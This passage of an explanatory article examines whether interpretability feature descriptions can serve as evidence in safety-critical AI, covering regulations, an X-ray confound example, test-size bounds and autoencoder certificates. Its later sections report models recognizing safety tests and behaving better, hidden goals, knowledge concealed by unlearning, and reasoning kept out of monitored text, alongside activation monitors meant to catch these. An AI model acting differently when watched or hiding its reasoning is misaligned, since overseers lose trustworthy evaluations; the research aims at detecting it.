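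The researchers chose these examples to show what can go wrong, and say they aren't a representative sample. Some of the odd results may also have little to do with the latents. The network picked its words partly at random, with the same random seed each time, so any small disturbance could have changed the output from baseball to soccer. Adding a random direction of the same size, or repeating each prompt with many seeds, would have shown whether this happened.

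The example in the paper's title is harder to dismiss. One of the three "references to coffee" latents, in layer 29, is active on the word piece "coff," including in "coffin." When the researchers strongly suppressed it, the network completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin." The latent's effect on the output matches what activates it, and only the description is wrong. A single sentence about a funeral reveals this error, which a test on coffee-related and random text would almost always miss because such text rarely mentions coffins.

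## Can safety-critical systems rely on such explanations?

Describing a "coff" feature as "references to coffee" did no harm, because nothing depended on the description. In a car or a hospital, a similar mistake could contribute to a death. Developers of safety-critical systems have to convince regulators, and often themselves, that the systems are safe. A description that raters approve of could be part of the evidence, but how much it adds depends on what the developer has to prove.

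### What the rules for driving and medicine require

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. For example, a camera system may work as built and still miss a pedestrian who is carrying a large mirror. Under the standard, developers look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and test the car in familiar and unfamiliar situations. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers safety requirements, data, design, testing and the evidence for an overall argument that the vehicle is safe. Neither document requires descriptions of a network's internal features. A developer could offer such descriptions as supporting evidence, but would still have to show that the vehicle behaves safely.

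The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for uses it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives safety components in transport infrastructure and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

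Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, what it can provide to help explain its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 86 gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

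None of these articles requires descriptions of internal features. A hospital could probably satisfy Article 13 with clear information about when an X-ray program is accurate and when it isn't, without describing any features. Article 14 might even count against some explanations, because an explanation that makes a doctor more willing to accept the program's answer, right or wrong, makes automation bias worse.

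The link is weaker still for cars because they need approval under separate vehicle laws. The Act's high-risk duties therefore don't apply to them directly, although the Commission has to take those duties into account when it adds rules under the vehicle laws.

More detailed technical standards could change this. A high-risk system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so many developers will follow the standards more closely than the law's articles. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing, only the standard on quality management had been published by October 2026, and the rest were still in development. One of those could still recommend a way of explaining outputs, so developers don't yet know what evidence of transparency will be enough.

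### Approved descriptions and a hospital's stamp

A description could pass its tests and still be dangerous. Yan and colleagues imagine an X-ray feature that responds to a hospital's markings rather than to cloudy lungs. Suppose the marking is a stamp in the corner of the X-ray, and the feature is described as "lung opacity," a cloudy area that can be a sign of pneumonia.

Suppose a probing dataset contains 1,000 X-rays. The one hospital that stamps its X-rays treats serious lung disease and supplied 200 of them, of which 180 show an opacity. Only 20 of the other 800 do. The next two rows of the table show what happens when two new hospitals start using the network, one that doesn't stamp its X-rays and one that happens to put the same stamp as the first hospital on all of its X-rays.

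| X-rays | Number | Show an opacity | Activate the feature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing dataset | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 180 |
| New hospital, no stamp | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| New hospital, same stamp | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

On the probing dataset, the description has 90 percent recall, 90 percent precision, and a correlation of 0.875 with the activations. These would be excellent scores for a real feature. Radiologists shown the X-rays that activate the feature would approve "lung opacity" nine times out of ten, and they would surely agree that lung opacity is a reason to suspect pneumonia. Both human ratios from the 2019 study would be high.

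At the new hospital with the stamp, the description has a recall of 10 percent. The network may diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients and cite a lung opacity that isn't there. Doctors have a fair chance of catching this error because they can see that the lung is clear. The problem is worse at the hospital without a stamp, where the feature never activates. The network may therefore label a patient with pneumonia "normal," and the explanation won't mention lung opacity or prompt the doctor to look for it.

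The developer would need different X-rays rather than better raters, because the radiologists made no mistakes. The developer could write the description without one hospital's X-rays and then test it on them, or erase the stamp from cloudy X-rays and add it to clear ones. If the feature activates only when the stamp is present, a single pair of edited images would be strong evidence against "lung opacity."

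Editing works only if someone already suspects the stamp. A developer who has never noticed it might test for differences in brightness, patient age or scanner make and find nothing. Testing at several hospitals doesn't require anyone to suspect the stamp, but it covers only those hospitals. A scanner bought next year could introduce a new cue that happens to correlate with disease.

An explanation also leaves out most of the network, as the short lists of channels in the 2019 study did. Suppose the X-ray network has one feature that responds to lung opacity and another that responds to the stamp, and an explanation lists only the opacity feature. Its description of that feature would be correct, but the diagnosis might still depend mostly on the stamp. To rule this out, the developer would have to measure how much of the decision the listed features account for, which rating the descriptions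 doesn't do.

### When an explanation makes errors harder to catch

An explanation could still be useful if it helped people notice when the network is wrong. In the 2019 ratings, explanations of wrong predictions tended to score lower, which gives some reason for hope. But some of them scored high on both ratios, so a doctor who treated low ratings as a warning would not be alerted to those errors.

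Those raters also had no decision to make, whereas the participants in Lai and Tan's experiment had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. Even highlighting random words made them follow the program's prediction more often. The participants weren't doctors, and missing a fake review is less serious than missing a case of pneumonia, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medicine. Still, the result is a reason not to treat people's willingness to follow a prediction as proof that an explanation is good.

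In a hypothetical example, a doctor reads 1,000 X-rays with a program that is right on 950 and wrong on 50. Without explanations, the doctor accepts 80 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. With explanations, those figures rise to 90 and 50 percent.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 760 | 855 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 25 |
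| All answers accepted | 780 | 880 |

The doctor now agrees with the program far more often and rejects 95 fewer correct answers. A survey would probably show that the explanations had increased trust. But the doctor also accepts a quarter more of the program's mistakes. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Rejecting a correct answer may lead only to a second scan, while accepting a wrong one may send a patient home with pneumonia.

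A trial that reported only how many answers doctors accepted, or how much they trusted the program, would not reveal the five additional mistakes. It should report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, and include enough wrong answers to measure how often doctors accept them. With only 50 wrong answers, a change from 20 accepted to 25 could easily be chance. A good explanation should lead doctors to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

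### How many images would be enough?

Safety cases often depend on rare failures, and a small test can say very little about those. Suppose a description or an explanation is wrong for a share *p* of images, and a developer checks *n* images chosen at random from those the system will meet. The probability of finding no errors at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one for which this probability is 5 percent:

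(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 2019 study used 320 photographs. Even if all 320 explanations had been flawless, the developer could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 0.9 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 images without an error. One error would raise the requirement to about 47,000.

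Even one failure in 10,000 images may be too many. A car that analyzes ten images a second would reach 10,000 in about 17 minutes. A single failure will rarely cause a crash, because the car combines many images and usually has other sensors. But neighboring images are very similar, so failures are likely to come in runs, such as on every image of the same oddly lit truck. For the same reason, 30,000 consecutive images from one drive count as far fewer than 30,000 independent tests.

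The study's 12,800 answers all concern the same 320 photographs, so they don't change the calculation. A developer who counted the 6,400 answers about pictures as separate tests would get a bound of 0.05 percent, about one-twentieth of the correct value.

Raters' mistakes are another limit. In the importance-sampling study, raters on Mechanical Turk were wrong about 23 percent of the time. If 20 such raters judged each image and made their mistakes independently, a majority would still be wrong about roughly one image in 500, or nearly 60 in a test of 30,000. That is far too many to confirm a failure rate of three in 30,000, though crowd ratings may still be good enough to find descriptions that are often wrong. Careful experts could do better but would cost more.

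All these figures hold only if the test images are a random sample of the images the system will process in use. Thirty thousand X-rays from the stamping hospital would bound the failure rate only at that hospital. If other hospitals didn't stamp their X-rays, the failure rate there could be 100 percent.

### A certificate for the autoencoder

Even accurate descriptions of a sparse autoencoder's latents can't fully explain a network if the autoencoder's reconstruction loses information that the network relies on. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) proposes a mathematical certificate that the reconstruction has kept enough of that information.

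They replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the remaining layers of the language model run as usual. They then measure the loss, here in bits, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. To keep the loss finite, they mix every prediction with a uniform guess over all tokens. On one set of passages they collect a pool of all the latents that become active, and they use new passages for the test. The certificate starts from this inequality:

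R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη

R(M) is the original model's average loss on text of this kind. R(h) is the model's average loss when it runs on a reconstruction that uses only latents from the pool, and ε is the average size of the change in loss the reconstruction causes. The last term accounts for passages that need a latent outside the pool, where η is the probability of such a passage and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. These are all estimated from a sample, so the final certificate adds an allowance for sampling error.

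In layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, or 7.17 in total. With 10,000 test passages, sampling error adds about 0.75 bits, giving a certificate of 7.92 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from treating all of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens as equally likely. The table gives results for all eight layers they tested, and "lowest possible certificate" is the value with unlimited test passages. The original model's loss is 5.29 bits.

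| Layer | Loss with reconstruction | Same top prediction as the original | Lowest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 8 | 15.15 | 0.0% | 25.24 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 49.6% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

Testing more passages can't bring layers 4 to 16 below 16.97. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that early and late layers differ because the later reconstructions are closer to the real activations and the layers that follow amplify the remaining errors less. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 Small, so this isn't a general rule about depth.

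Layer 16 misses the threshold by only 0.08 bits. About 0.88 bits of its total come from passages that need latents outside the pool, and in layer 30 a larger pool made that term almost disappear. A larger pool might bring layer 16 under the threshold too. Layers 4 and 8 have no such easy fix. Their reconstructions almost never lead to the original model's top prediction. This result is so poor that the test may be partly responsible, because it keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents, even if the autoencoder was trained with a different rule.

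The threshold is also very generous. Layer 20 passes with enough data, although the model's top prediction changes 64 percent of the time when it runs on the reconstruction. An explanation based on those latents would often explain a different answer from the one the model gave. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal give an example from layer 12, which fails. The prompt states that no musician is completely silent on stage and that Mira is a violinist, and the original model correctly continues "Mira is not completely" with "silent." When the model runs on the layer-12 reconstruction, it predicts an exclamation mark. At layer 24 it predicts "silent," and one of the most active latents promotes "silent," "silence" and "quiet." Comparing the original and reconstructed predictions on each input before showing anyone an explanation would take little effort, and it would be more informative about a single decision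 than the certificate.

Rare but severe failures can also go undetected because the certificate concerns an average. The loss on one passage can change by at most about 17 bits, so a complete failure on one passage in 10,000 would change the average by less than 0.002 bits.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the certificate doesn't cover whether features are understandable or what they cause. Shuffling all 131,072 descriptions, so that the latent for "silent" was described as "fur," would not change the certificate, so it isn't evidence that any description is right. With a stricter threshold, it could become a useful entry requirement for explanations based on autoencoders.

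### Where a fallible description is still useful

Descriptions are much easier to justify when people treat them as leads to test. Suppose an explainer looks at the regions that activate the X-ray feature and writes "text or symbols in the corner of the image." A developer can test this description without trusting it, by erasing the stamps and checking whether the diagnoses change. A wrong description would waste only an afternoon of work. If the diagnoses do change, the developer can crop the corners out of the training images, collect cloudy X-rays from hospitals that don't stamp them, or do both, and then measure accuracy at a new hospital.

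This is close to how Kuwajima and colleagues wanted developers to use their ratios when they suggested collecting more photographs of similar dog breeds. The suggestion is reasonable as long as the developer then checks whether the new photographs reduced the errors. The safety argument would rest on that check, and the explanation would serve to help the developer choose the right photographs to collect.

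Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view of sparse autoencoders after working on them for much of 2024. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that the team has given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks and now judges methods by their performance on concrete tasks. For most of its work on autoencoders, the team had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, and had found it hard to say how much a better score mattered.

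One of their concrete tasks bears directly on safety. It involved probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a chosen concept from a network's activations. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. The result is a serious disappointment for anyone who hoped that readable features would also be reliable, because the X-ray network's problem was poor performance on unfamiliar data.

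The team still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want, but that autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses when they don't. The stamp would be a good case for an autoencoder, since nobody would train a probe for a cue they had never noticed. Once researchers had noticed it, a set of X-rays with and without stamps would be the better tool.

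Researchers can sometimes fix a safety test without describing any features. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behavior fell unexpectedly to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Nanda and colleagues recount that researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, then subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The rate rose to about 8 percent. Using autoencoders worked no better than using this single pair of prompts.

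More recent work relies somewhat more on descriptions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons in language models based on the passages that activate them most, their automatic descriptions and their contribution to the output. They then used these neurons to detect harmful text, without training on labeled examples. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A trained classifier is therefore usually the better choice for a company that has thousands of examples of a known danger. If the danger is new and there are no examples, a neuron with a suitable description could provide a detector immediately.

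Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons help an auditor uncover hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. In another experiment, they studied methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, most of which appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Testing only the model's answers could easily have missed this, because a model that hides knowledge may answer the same way as one that lacks it. This is a strong reason to look inside a network, even with imperfect tools.

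Tools that turn whole activations into text have had similar uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used theirs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked these findings with independent methods, which was necessary because many of the tool's detailed claims are false. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it.

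### Anthropic's monitors

The need for such tools may be growing, because the main way people monitor language models, reading their answers and written reasoning, is becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that reads activations could catch things that a text monitor would miss. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term attempt to understand networks fully and toward work that should help safety within about 18 months.

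Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitoring deployed models. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, but a monitor can be worth running long before anyone should depend on it.

Suppose 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, and a monitor flags 80 of them along with one in every thousand harmless conversations. It raises about 1,080 alarms, of which only 7 percent are real. Reviewers can read 1,080 conversations, so the monitor finds 80 dangerous ones that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The other 20 get through if the monitor is the only safeguard, but a separate safeguard that stops 90 percent of what the monitor misses would reduce that number to two.

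The second figure holds only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. If the separate safeguard is a language model that reads the monitor's texts, a false but plausible text could mislead both, and nearly all of the 20 might get through. A check on what the system does, such as a limit on which files it can change or a brake that responds to a radar signal, doesn't depend on any description of a feature.
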